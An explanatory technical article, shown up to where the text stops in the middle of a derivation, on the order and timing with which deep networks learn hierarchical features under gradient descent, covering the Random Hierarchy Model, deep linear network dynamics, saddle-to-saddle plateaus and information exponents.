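# How deep networks learn hierarchical features: the order and timing of levels under gradient descent

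## What does it mean for a network to learn a hierarchy level by level?

Deep learning fits networks of simple numerical units, stacked in many layers, to large collections of examples. Much of this data has parts inside parts. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) uses a picture of a dog as an example: the dog has a head, a body and legs, the head has eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of those is made up of edges and textures. Sentences similarly break up into clauses and then words. Networks trained on images develop a similar arrangement, in which units close to the input respond to edges and units further in respond to shapes or entire objects. Training starts from random numbers and nobody tells the network what an eye is, so the arrangement must come from the training itself. There are only partial answers so far to how this happens, in what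 order the levels appear and how long each one takes.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the network, its weights and biases. The function works in stages. Each stage, or layer, takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values by zero:

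a_k = σ(W_k a_{k−1} + b_k), with a_0 = x.

Here a_k is the list that layer k outputs, W_k and b_k are that layer's weights and biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. Layer 1 is nearest the input. The list a_k is the network's representation of the input at layer k, and a feature is any property of the input that this list encodes, such as an edge at a certain spot or the presence of a head. A layer's width is its number of units. Many experiments on hierarchies use convolutional networks, in which each unit receives only a small patch of the layer below and the layer applies the same weights to every patch.

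Training needs P examples x_i with known answers y_i, and a loss, which is a single number for how wrong the network currently is:

Loss(θ) = (1/P) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i),

where ℓ compares one prediction with one answer. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little way downhill:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇Loss(θ_t).

The constant η is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of all P, which makes the descent "stochastic". Backpropagation computes the slopes for all layers in one backward pass, so ordinary training changes every layer at every step, with no rule that the lower layers must learn first.

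The aim of training is generalisation, meaning good performance on examples not used in training. A low training loss does not guarantee this, because large networks can reach zero training loss even on randomly assigned labels, where there is no pattern to find. The sample complexity P* is the number of training examples a network needs before its error on new data drops below a chosen value.

For a task without special structure, P* is impractically large, because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension (the "curse of dimensionality"). In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with ImageNet, a standard collection of about 10^7 pictures whose effective dimension is around 50. A generic task of that dimension would need more than 10^20 examples. Networks learn ImageNet anyway,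 so its pictures must have a lot of structure, and hierarchy is a leading candidate. If a network can replace each small group of pixels with the part it depicts, and each group of parts with the larger part they form, the problem gets smaller at every stage.

### Layers and levels, steps and examples

"Level by level" can describe several different findings, and papers often report one as if it were another.

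Levels are steps in the data's hierarchy, as distinct from the network's layers. Level 1 joins visible symbols into the smallest parts, and level L is the top. Suppose that, after training, a network's layer 2 encodes the smallest parts and layer 3 encodes the next larger ones. We would then know where the network encodes each kind of part, but not whether it learned the smallest parts first, since both could have appeared at the same time.

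Training time τ is the number of gradient steps, and training set size P is the number of distinct examples. To measure how much data each level needs, a researcher can train many networks to the end, each on a larger training set than the last, and record which levels each one has learned. Fixing the training set and tracking one network during training shows how many steps each level takes. The order in which networks learn the levels as P grows need not match the order as τ grows. A level might need many examples to be detectable at all, but take only a few steps to learn once the training set has enough of them.

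Two common practices obscure this difference. The first is online training, where every step uses fresh examples, so a network that has taken τ steps with batches of B examples has seen τB of them. If a level appears late in such a run, we can't tell from the curve alone whether the cause is too few examples or slow progress of the weights. The second is plotting results against epochs, or full passes through the training set. With batches of 128, one epoch is 8 steps for a training set of P = 1,024 examples and 512 steps for P = 65,536, so curves that line up in epochs may be far apart in steps.

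In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) plot training time τ and training set size P as separate axes of one diagram. They studied diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. With a moderate-sized training set, a model trained on a simple grammar learned only the lower levels before it began to reproduce its training examples. With a larger set, it had time to learn all the levels, a difference that is visible only when both τ and P are taken into account.

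### The lazy and feature-learning regimes

A very wide network can fit its data with hardly any change to its internal features, and in that case there is nothing to put in order. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a doctoral thesis, describes this lazy regime through an approximation that holds when the weights stay close to their random starting values θ_0:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + (θ − θ_0) · ∇_θ f(x; θ_0).

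The gradient on the right depends on the input and the random initialization, but not on anything the network has learned, so its entries act as fixed features. Training only sets how much each one contributes to the output. The network then behaves as a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Lazy training still has an order, because it fits some components of the target function much faster than others. But these components are combinations of the fixed features, and no layer learns new features from those learned in the layer below.

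In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far from their initial values and the representations change to suit the task. Which regime a wide network falls into depends largely on the size of its output at initialization. Under the usual scaling, the output of a network of width H starts at order one, and tiny changes to a huge number of weights add up to a good fit. Dividing the output by a further factor of √H makes it start close to zero, and the weights then have to move substantially to fit the data.

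The maximal-update parametrisation is a scaling rule that achieves this for deep networks. In the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, it is the standard scaling of the hidden layers plus that extra factor of 1/√H at the last layer. The rule lets theorists study feature learning in very wide networks, which they like because such networks fit their training data easily and behave in a way that stops depending on the exact width. With ordinary scaling, widening a network pushes it towards the lazy regime, and the effect under study disappears.

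The choice between lazy training and feature learning matters greatly for hierarchical data. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in the lazy regime on data where every possible input can occur, the networks needed exponentially many examples, even though their architecture matched the structure of the data exactly. Petrini adds that if the rules allow only a small fraction of inputs, kernel methods may avoid this exponential requirement too. Feature learning does not always help, however. On images, networks without convolutional patches often do better in the lazy regime.

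### The Random Hierarchy Model

Real images do not come with a list of their parts, so nobody can say exactly when a network has learned level 2 of a photograph. The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced, replaces the photograph with a string from an artificial grammar whose every rule the experimenter knows.

1. Choose the number of levels L, and give each level, as well as the visible string, its own vocabulary of v symbols.
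2. For every symbol at every level, draw m different groups of s symbols from the vocabulary one level down. These are the symbol's rules. The draw is random, except that no group may belong to two different symbols.
3. Freeze the rules. They now define one instance of the model.
4. To generate a string, pick a symbol at level L, replace it by one of its m groups with equal probability, do the same to each symbol in that group, and continue down to the visible symbols.

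The m groups that belong to one symbol are synonyms, since they differ but stand for the same thing. No two symbols can share a group, so the grammar is unambiguous. This rule also requires mv ≤ v^s, because there are only v^s possible groups.

In this example, v = 16, m = 4, L = 3 and s = 2. The visible symbols are the letters a to p, the level-1 symbols are the numbers 1 to 16, the level-2 symbols are the capitals A to P, and the level-3 symbols are the Greek letters α to π. The top symbol is γ. The table gives the rules that matter for one string, with an invented but legal set of draws.

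| Level | Symbol | Its four synonyms | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | γ | C H / F A / K K / N D | F A |
| 2 | F | 7 2 / 12 5 / 3 3 / 9 16 | 12 5 |
| 2 | A | 1 14 / 7 11 / 15 2 / 4 8 | 7 11 |
| 1 | 12 | b k / e e / m a / p c | m a |
| 1 | 5 | d h / a m / j o / n b | d h |
| 1 | 7 | c f / g p / k b / o l | k b |
| 1 | 11 | a a / f i / h d / l n | l n |

So γ becomes F A, then 12 5 7 11, and finally m a d h k b l n. The learner receives only the eight letters.

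Producing the string took seven choices (one at the top, two in the middle, four at the bottom) with four options each. Each top symbol therefore yields 4^7 = 16,384 strings, and the 16 top symbols together yield 16·4^7 = 262,144. This is one in 16,384 of the 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible eight-letter strings. Only 3·16·4 = 192 rules generate all 262,144. A learner that found the rules would need to store only those 192 instead of memorising every string, which is the reason for wanting a network to discover the levels.

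Reading a string is easy if you know the rules. Each legal pair of symbols has exactly one parent, so eight letters reduce to four numbers, the numbers to two capitals, and the capitals to one Greek letter. Learning the rules is difficult because the numbers and capitals never appear in the data.

Researchers train networks on such strings in two ways. In classification, the top symbol is one of n_c class labels, and the network must predict it from the string. In training without labels, the top symbol is drawn uniformly from the v symbols, and the network must predict missing letters or generate whole strings. The running example has 16 possible top symbols in both cases.

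The RHM's tree always has the same shape, all rules at a level are equally common, and no string has two readings. Favero points out that natural language, by contrast, has branches of varying length, ambiguity, and some dependence on context that no grammar of this type can express. The equal frequencies probably matter most for timing. Petrini suggests that if some symbols were much rarer than others, as some words are, the rare ones would take more examples to learn, and the RHM's sharp transitions might blur into the gradual curves that real data tend to produce.

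### Measuring which levels a network has learned

If a network has learned that "m a" and "e e" both stand for 12, then swapping one for the other should leave its deeper representations alone. Synonym sensitivity turns this into a number. Let R_ℓ be the operation that replaces every level-ℓ group in a string by one of its synonyms and leaves everything above as it was. The sensitivity of layer k to level-ℓ swaps is

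S_{k,ℓ} = ⟨‖a_k(x) − a_k(R_ℓ x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖a_k(x) − a_k(y)‖²⟩,

where x and y are unrelated strings and the brackets denote averages. The numerator is how far the representation moves under the swap. The denominator is how far apart two arbitrary strings lie, and without it a layer with tiny activations would look insensitive to everything. A value near 1 means that the layer treats the swapped string like a new one; a value near 0 means that the layer has merged the synonyms.

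A level-1 swap might turn m a d h k b l n into e e j o c f a a. All eight letters change, but the level-1 symbols are still 12 5 7 11, so a layer that encodes those symbols gives the same output for both strings and S_{k,1} is zero. Its output still changes under a level-2 swap, which could replace 12 5 with 3 3. Only a layer that encodes the level-2 symbols, F and A, would give the same output after that swap.

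Cagnetta and colleagues measured these sensitivities in a four-layer convolutional network trained to classify strings with L = 3, s = 2 and n_c = m = v = 8. Insensitivity to level-ℓ swaps began at layer ℓ + 1. The extra layer is needed because one linear step is generally not enough to remove the sensitivity. In the running example, a single weighted sum of a letter pair must satisfy 16·3 = 48 conditions to take the same value on all four synonyms of every symbol, but it has only 16·2 = 32 weights.

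So the order of the layers follows the order of the levels. As the training set grew, however, the sensitivities to all three levels fell together, at the same P. Every point on those curves came from a separate network trained until its loss was almost zero, so the experiment does not measure the order in τ. The match between layers and levels therefore does not show that a network finished level 1 before moving on to level 2.

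The other main measurement applies to networks that generate strings. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, had a trained diffusion model generate 1,024 strings and checked each against the grammar. The accuracy A_ℓ is the share of strings that obey the level-ℓ rules. In the string m a d h k b p c, for example, all four pairs are legal at level 1 and stand for 12 5 7 12. If 7 12 is not among the 64 legal pairs one level up, the string passes at level 1 but fails at level 2, like a sentence made of real words in an impossible order.

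At each level, 64 of the 256 possible pairs are legal, so a random pair is legal one time in four. A string of random letters satisfies level 1 in all four places one time in 256. A model that had learned only level 1 would by chance satisfy level 2 in one string out of 16, and the full grammar in one out of 64. Accuracy well above these chance rates is evidence that the model has learned a rule.

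A perfect score at every level does not prove generalisation, because a model that copied its training strings would also achieve it. Favero and colleagues therefore stopped training early and checked for copies. Unlike in classification, the models in their experiments learned the levels one after another, lowest first, both as P grew and in online training.

They also found that the model began to obey the rules of level ℓ at about the same training set size at which its internal layers stopped responding to synonym swaps at level ℓ − 1. This fits the idea that the network builds on what it has merged. Learning which pairs of numbers are legal is much easier once the network has stopped distinguishing the four spellings of each number. But this is a correlation across training set sizes, so it does not show how one change causes the other during a run.

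### The open problem

In the conclusion of the paper that introduced the RHM, Cagnetta and colleagues call a detailed description of the gradient-descent dynamics of deep networks a "formidable challenge". They hoped that their model would make it easier, because synonym sensitivity is a well-defined quantity that theorists can follow. Two years later, Favero pointed to a theory of how much data diffusion models need for each level, but wrote that a complete dynamical theory of how hierarchical features form across layers "remains elusive". He added that such a theory should explain the time scales of the different levels.

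There is not yet a complete theory of how networks learn the RHM. Given L, s, m and v, a network, a learning rate and a training set of size P, such a theory would predict S_{k,ℓ} for every layer and level at every training time τ. This would include when each curve starts to fall, how steeply it falls, and whether the network must learn level 1 before level 2.

Learning across layers is hard to analyze because the layers depend on one another throughout training. The gradient that updates layer 1 passes down through the layers above, which start out random, and layer 2 must fit an input that shifts whenever layer 1 changes. For networks with a single hidden layer, theorists can avoid some of this difficulty by treating the units as a kind of fluid and writing an equation for its flow. Petrini notes that with more layers this description loses its compact form and becomes infeasible to track.

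In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) observe that most results on optimisation still concern two or three layers, and then prove that a deep convolutional network can learn the RHM efficiently by gradient descent. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) contains a related proof for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. Both proofs train the layers one at a time, so the bottom-up order is built into the training procedure. Neither proof shows when each level would be learned if all the layers trained together.

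## Why does learning come in steps, even in linear networks?

For one kind of deep network, the deep linear network, theorists can solve the equations of training even though all the layers change at once. It has several layers but no nonlinear function between them, so its output is the input multiplied by one matrix after another:

f(x) = W_D ··· W_2 W_1 x,

where D is the number of weight layers. These matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so one layer could compute anything that D layers can. Training is a different matter, because the gradient for each matrix depends on all the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the whole training path for a special class of starting weights. They found long plateaus followed by rapid improvements, much like the ones seen in nonlinear networks. *There Will Be a Scientific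 Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists the deep linear network among the minimal models whose learning dynamics theorists can solve.

### Singular modes

Assume the inputs are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then everything a linear network can learn from the data is in the input–output correlation matrix C, the average of y xᵀ over the training examples. Each entry of C measures how strongly one output correlates with one input.

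The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate pieces:

C = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …, with s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ …

Each piece is a singular mode, which consists of an input pattern v, a matching output pattern u, and a singular value s that gives the strength of the link between them. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. A trained network has W_2 W_1 = C (taking two layers for now), so we can track learning by measuring how much of each mode W_2 W_1 contains. This amount, a = uᵀ W_2 W_1 v, starts near zero and ends at s.

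### The S-shaped curve

Suppose that the starting weights line up with the modes, so that each mode has its own channel through the hidden layer. Two numbers then describe a mode: its strength c in the first layer and its strength d in the second, with a = cd. The mode adds ½(s − cd)² to the loss, and gradient descent with small steps gives

dc/dt = d(s − cd) and dd/dt = c(s − cd).

Here t = ητ is the learning rate η multiplied by the number of steps τ. Each layer changes at a rate proportional to the strength of the other layer. When both are close to zero, both change slowly, which causes the plateau.

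When the layers start out balanced, with c = d, they stay balanced. The product rule then gives one equation for the whole mode:

da/dt = d·dc/dt + c·dd/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is small, fast in the middle, and slow again as a approaches s. Starting from a(0) = ε, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/ε − 1)e^(−2st)).

Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

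t_half = (1/2s) · ln(s/ε − 1).

In a single-layer network, learning doesn't depend on a second factor growing first. The equation is db/dt = s − b, so every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap per unit of time, and all modes are half learned at about t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The table compares the half-learning times.

| Mode strength s | Two layers, ε = 0.001 | Two layers, ε = 0.000001 | One layer |
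|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the times in the second column are 104, 190 and 345 steps. The one-layer network can represent the same functions, so depth must cause the staggered times.

Smaller starting weights make the steps more distinct. A mode takes about 2.2/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength for any ε, but the wait before the rise grows with ln(1/ε). With ε = 0.001, the mode with s = 1 passes 10% slightly before the mode with s = 2 reaches 90%, so the two rises overlap. With ε = 0.000001, the stronger mode reaches 90% at t ≈ 4.2 and the weaker one does not pass 10% until t ≈ 5.8, and the loss is nearly flat between those times.

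In real training, the weights do not start out lined up with the modes, but in simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks that started with small random weights still followed the formula closely. They saw similar behavior on the same task in a network with a tanh nonlinearity, which is almost linear for small inputs, but warned that this probably depends on the problem.

### More layers

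With D balanced layers, the equation becomes

da/dt = D · a^(2 − 2/D) · (s − a).

For D = 1 this is the one-layer equation, and for D = 2 it is the one solved above. With three layers the growth term is a^(4/3), which is much smaller than a when a is close to zero. At ε = 0.001, the half-learning times for s = 4, 2 and 1 rise to about 2.37, 4.66 and 9.14. These times understate the delay because they keep ε fixed, and ε is the mode's initial strength through the whole network. Two layers that each start at 0.032 give ε = 0.001, but three such layers give only 0.00003, and the mode with s = 1 is then half-learned at t ≈ 31. The wait grows with the logarithm of 1/ε for two layers and as a power, (1/ε)^(1 − 2/D), for more.

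Depth does not have to slow training this much. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to about 100 layers on the MNIST handwritten digits, tuning the learning rate for each depth. When the starting weights were aligned with the modes, the number of training steps needed levelled off as the networks got deeper. With ordinary random weights, training time kept growing with depth. A product of many such matrices shrinks most directions almost to nothing, so most modes start with a tiny ε. Training time did not keep growing when the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

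### From saddle to saddle

The same steps show up in the loss landscape, the surface formed by the loss over all possible weights. Take three modes with s = 4, 2 and 1. Each mode stops changing at either a = 0 or a = s, so there are eight combinations at which training could rest. Only the one with all three modes learned is a minimum. The others are saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. From tiny weights, training passes close to four of these resting points:

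(0, 0, 0) → (4, 0, 0) → (4, 2, 0) → (4, 2, 1).

The loss at these points is 10.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The gradient is small near each saddle, so the loss plateaus. The strongest remaining mode is the first to grow large enough to end the plateau. Each transition raises the rank of the network's overall matrix, the number of modes it contains, by one.

Random batches do not change this order much. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derived an equation with noise for each mode, assuming balanced and aligned weights. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode, then dies away if the labels contain no noise. In a six-layer network, stochastic gradient descent learned five modes in the same order as ordinary gradient descent, but more slowly. Experiments without the two assumptions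 agreed qualitatively.

The choice of optimiser can matter more. Muon, for example, adjusts each weight update so that its singular values are roughly equal. In the linear model, weak modes then grow at the same rate as strong ones, so the strong modes are no longer learned first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines the practical effects of changing an optimiser's preference for simple solutions in this way.

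Saddles of this kind also occur outside linear networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a single account of them that covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They measure simplicity by how many units a function needs, where a unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (one set of patch weights) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the input).

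The argument starts with a narrow network whose gradient is zero. Adding a unit with all its weights at zero, in an architecture where such a unit outputs nothing, leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero. The narrow network's resting point therefore also exists in the wider network, where it is typically a saddle. If the extra unit's weights are exactly zero, they stay zero during training, so the wide network keeps behaving like a narrow one. In linear networks, and in those whose nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), units whose weights are copies or multiples of one another also keep a wide network behaving like a narrower one.

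A real network never starts exactly in such a state, so something must keep it close. Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms, and the one in linear networks comes from the data. Early in training, weights grow along each mode in proportion to e^(st), where s is the mode's strength. If they start at 0.001 and the two strongest modes have s = 4 and s = 2, the weights along the second mode have reached only 0.03 when those along the first reach 1. All the units therefore line up with the strongest mode and behave like a single unit.

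In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, learning comes in steps because random differences in the units' starting values let one unit grow large while the rest stay small. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a unit. A unit that starts at 0.002 grows towards infinity as t approaches 500, when a unit that started at 0.001 has only reached 0.002.

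The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Adding units hardly affected linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Starting with larger random weights shortened the plateaus in both.

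This account does not cover every network. A two-layer tanh network with small weights also aligns with one direction at first, but this alignment does not keep it equivalent to a single unit, so Zhang and colleagues expect no general saddle-to-saddle behaviour there. Their analysis of the dynamics is also limited to two layers. For deeper networks they offer a conjecture and simulations, and they leave open which layers take on new units at each step. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) gives a partial result for the first escape from near-zero weights. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer k's weight matrix exceeds the others by a factor of at least k^(1/4), so a single mode dominates more strongly in deeper layers. A separate theory covers the length of plateaus in nonlinear networks.

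Because weak modes take so long to learn, a network may miss them if training stops at a fixed time. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, studied flow matching, a way of training models to turn random noise into data. Their linear models moved from saddle to saddle, and smaller clusters in the data took progressively longer to learn. A model stopped too early leaves some clusters out of its samples. This looks like a permanent failure, but more training would fix it. They saw similar behaviour in nonlinear models trained on clusters of unequal size.

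### A tree of categories

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals against plants, before finer ones, such as birds against fish. Psychologists had reproduced this order in simulated networks but had not explained it mathematically. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derived the order from the S-shaped curve. The table below adapts the paper's small example, in which the input identifies an item and the network must output that item's properties.

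| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each item has its own input unit and the loss is summed over the four items, this table is the correlation matrix. It has four modes, one for what all four items share and one each for the animal–plant, canary–salmon and oak–rose splits.

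We can find the strength s of the animal–plant mode by giving each animal a weight of ½ and each plant −½, then adding up each column. "Grows" cancels out, "moves" gives 1, "has roots" gives −1, and the last four columns give ½ or −½. The squares of these sums add up to 3, so s = √3 ≈ 1.73. For the canary–salmon mode, the weights are 1/√2 and −1/√2. "Moves" now cancels because both animals do it, and only flying and swimming remain. The squares add up to 1, so s = 1. A broad split is stronger because it reflects properties shared by whole groups as well as those of single items, while a fine split reflects only those of single items.

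The same calculation gives √7 ≈ 2.65 for the mode that all four items share. With ε = 0.001, the network half-learns this shared mode at t ≈ 1.49, the animal–plant split at 2.15 and the two finer splits at 3.45. The hidden layer first represents the four items similarly, then separates animals from plants, and finally separates the individual items. A one-layer network would learn all these distinctions at about the same time.

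Learning in stages also causes temporary errors. Once the network has learned the first two modes but not the third, which separates canary from salmon, it treats the two alike, and its output for "salmon flies" approaches 0.5. The output falls back to the correct value, 0, when the network learns the third mode. Saxe and colleagues compared these errors to children's false beliefs, like the belief that worms have bones, and proved that one-layer networks never make such errors.

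They also analysed a more general tree, in which properties pass down the branches and change at random with a small probability along the way. Broader splits again had larger singular values, but a split's height in the tree affects when it is learned only through its singular value. If the items in different middle-level groups are unusually unlike one another, the middle-level distinctions can have the largest singular values, and the network then learns them first.

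In the ordinary case, a network learns the tree from the top down, but the diffusion models that Favero and colleagues trained on the RHM learned the lowest level first. These findings are compatible because the data differ. Being an animal shows directly in a visible property, movement, whereas a high-level symbol in the RHM shows only through combinations of lower symbols, each of which has several synonyms.

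### Abstract representations, layer by layer

The solutions so far describe the network as a whole. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out what happens inside each layer when the data are red and blue squares and circles, which vary in two concepts, shape and colour. In each layer, subtracting the average representation of the red circles from that of the red squares gives a direction that stands for shape, and doing the same for the blue items gives another. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, so α = 1 means that the layer encodes shape in the same way for both colours.

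Two modes determine this score. One separates squares from circles. The other is an interaction, which puts red squares and blue circles on one side and blue squares and red circles on the other. If ν is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, then

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

In a network with one hidden layer, the final score depends only on the data. If ν_x and ν_y are the values of the ratio ν for the inputs and the targets, training ends at ν = √(ν_x ν_y). For example, if ν_x ν_y = 0.25, then ν ends at 0.5 and the final score is 1/3.

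During training, however, the score α can rise well above its final value. When shape is the stronger mode, the network learns it first and α rises, then falls as the network learns the interaction mode. The smaller the starting weights, the closer the peak is to 1. The time spent near the peak grows with the logarithm of 1/(starting scale), so anyone who stopped training then could easily mistake a temporary state for the final one.

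For a network with K balanced hidden layers, the score in layer k is tied to the score in the last layer at every moment:

arctanh α_k(t) = (1 − k/K) · arctanh α_x + (k/K) · arctanh α_K(t),

where α_x is the score of the raw inputs. Suppose that K = 6 and the inputs have α_x = 0. When the last layer reaches 0.9, layer 3 is at 0.63 and layer 1 at 0.24. The curves have different heights, but they rise and fall together. Layer 1 does not finish its part before layer 6 starts.

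To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues assumed that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept. They then trained small convolutional residual networks on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, which violate these assumptions. As predicted, smaller starting weights gave higher peaks, deeper networks ended with higher scores, and the score rose from layer to layer within an eight-layer network. The comparison between layers used fully trained networks, so it supports the predicted heights but does not test whether the layers' curves move together in time.

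### Stages shared by every layer

In a balanced linear network with D layers, every layer holds the same share of a mode, a^(1/D), throughout training. When a new mode arrives, it grows in all the layers at once. Basu, Mukherjee and Vasudevan (2019), in *Layer Dynamics of Linearised Neural Nets*, showed that something similar holds without perfect balance. For any two neighbouring layers,

d/dt (W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1}) = d/dt (W_k W_kᵀ),

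so the overall sizes of the two layers can never drift further apart than a limit set by the starting weights. They also found that ReLU breaks this symmetry.

In a linear network, the upper layer can change before the lower one. The equations for c and d show that the weaker layer changes faster, because its rate depends on the strength of the other. Saxe used this in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* to model people learning to judge the angle of a line. The lower layer started out sensitive to angles and the upper layer started at zero, so the upper layer changed earlier and by more.

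The linear model explains why learning can come in steps, but each step corresponds to a mode of the data, not to a layer of the network. Extra layers don't help it with the RHM, because a stack of linear layers of any depth computes only weighted sums of the input, and a weighted sum generally cannot treat all synonyms alike. Merging the synonyms requires a nonlinear function between the layers, and once that is added, the modes no longer evolve independently.

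## What sets the length of the plateaus in nonlinear networks?

In a linear network, the weaker a mode is, the longer the network takes to learn it. In a nonlinear network, the time also depends on how the target is computed from the input. Two targets can use the same three input variables, yet the number of steps needed to learn them can be proportional to d for one and d² for the other, where d is the input's dimension.

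Theorists usually study plateau length in networks with two layers of weights, one into the hidden neurons and one out of them. The inputs are unstructured, typically lists of d independent Gaussian numbers. All the structure is in the target, the function that gives the correct answers.

### Single-index and multi-index targets

A single-index target depends on the input only through one hidden direction:

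y = φ(u·x),

where u is an unknown vector of length 1 and φ is the link function. With φ(z) = z², for example, the answer is the square of the input's component along u. A multi-index target depends on a few directions, as y = (u_1·x)(u_2·x) depends on two.

Hermite polynomials split a link function into components of increasing degree. Up to scaling, the first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. Any two are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian, so they separate a function much as singular modes separate a matrix. For example, z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z has a cubic and a linear component.

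The information exponent k is the lowest degree that appears in this sum, not counting the constant. It is 1 for z³, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced this number and showed that it controls how long training takes to get started.

### Why a random start gives a weak gradient

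Suppose the learner is a single neuron that already has the correct link function and only needs to find the direction u. Its weight vector w has length 1, and its progress is measured by the overlap q = w·u, which equals 1 when w = u. Random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular when d is large, so q starts at about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000.

The expected loss is a constant minus a sum of terms proportional to q^j, one for each degree j in the link function. Near q = 0 the lowest power dominates, and its slope is proportional to q^(k−1). Leaving out constants and noise, the overlap therefore grows as

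dq/dt = q^(k−1).

The table shows how long q takes to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under this equation, and how the number of examples grows with d when every step uses a new example.

| k | Example of φ(z) | Slope at q = 0.01 | Time to q = 0.5 | Examples (up to log factors for k ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z³ | 1 | 0.49 | d |
| 2 | z² | 0.01 | 3.9 | d |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.0001 | 98 | d² |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0.000001 | 4,998 | d³ |

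For k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially, like a mode in a two-layer linear network, and the wait is proportional to log d. For larger k, the wait is proportional to d^((k−2)/2).

Noise makes the number of examples grow faster than this. Each online step moves the weights by an amount proportional to δ/d, where δ is the step size. Over M steps, the noise along u adds up to about δ√M/d, which must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d. This limits δ to about √(d/M). For k ≥ 3, the equation for q gives M ≈ d^(k/2)/δ, and substituting the largest allowed δ gives M ≈ d^(k−1).

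Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these thresholds are sharp up to logarithmic factors when training starts with positive overlap. They also proved that once q is clearly above zero, the neuron needs only about d more examples, whatever the exponent. For k ≥ 2, training therefore uses almost all the data during the plateau. In their simulations with d = 3,000, runs that started at q = 0.5 quickly found u for both z² and z³ − 3z.

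All this assumes the neuron has the right link function. If a linear neuron is trained to fit z² − 1, the two functions share no Hermite component. The expected loss is then flat, and the neuron's weights drift without ever finding u.

### Learning the link function as well

A real network has to build the link function out of many neurons while it searches for u. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, studied this with the network

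f(x) = (1/H) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x),

where H is the number of hidden neurons, a_i is the output weight of neuron i, and w_i has length 1. The output weights learn faster than the first layer by a factor of 1/r, with r small. When both d and H are very large, the loss becomes

½ Σ_k (φ_k − σ_k ⟨a q^k⟩)².

Here k runs over all degrees, φ_k and σ_k are the Hermite coefficients of the link function and of σ, and the brackets denote an average over neurons. The network has learned the degree-k component when ⟨a q^k⟩ = φ_k/σ_k. Every neuron starts with q ≈ 0, so at first the network can fit only the constant component, which takes time of order r.

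The linear component comes next. While a and q are small, the differences between neurons follow

r·da/dt = σ_1φ_1 q and dq/dt = σ_1φ_1 a.

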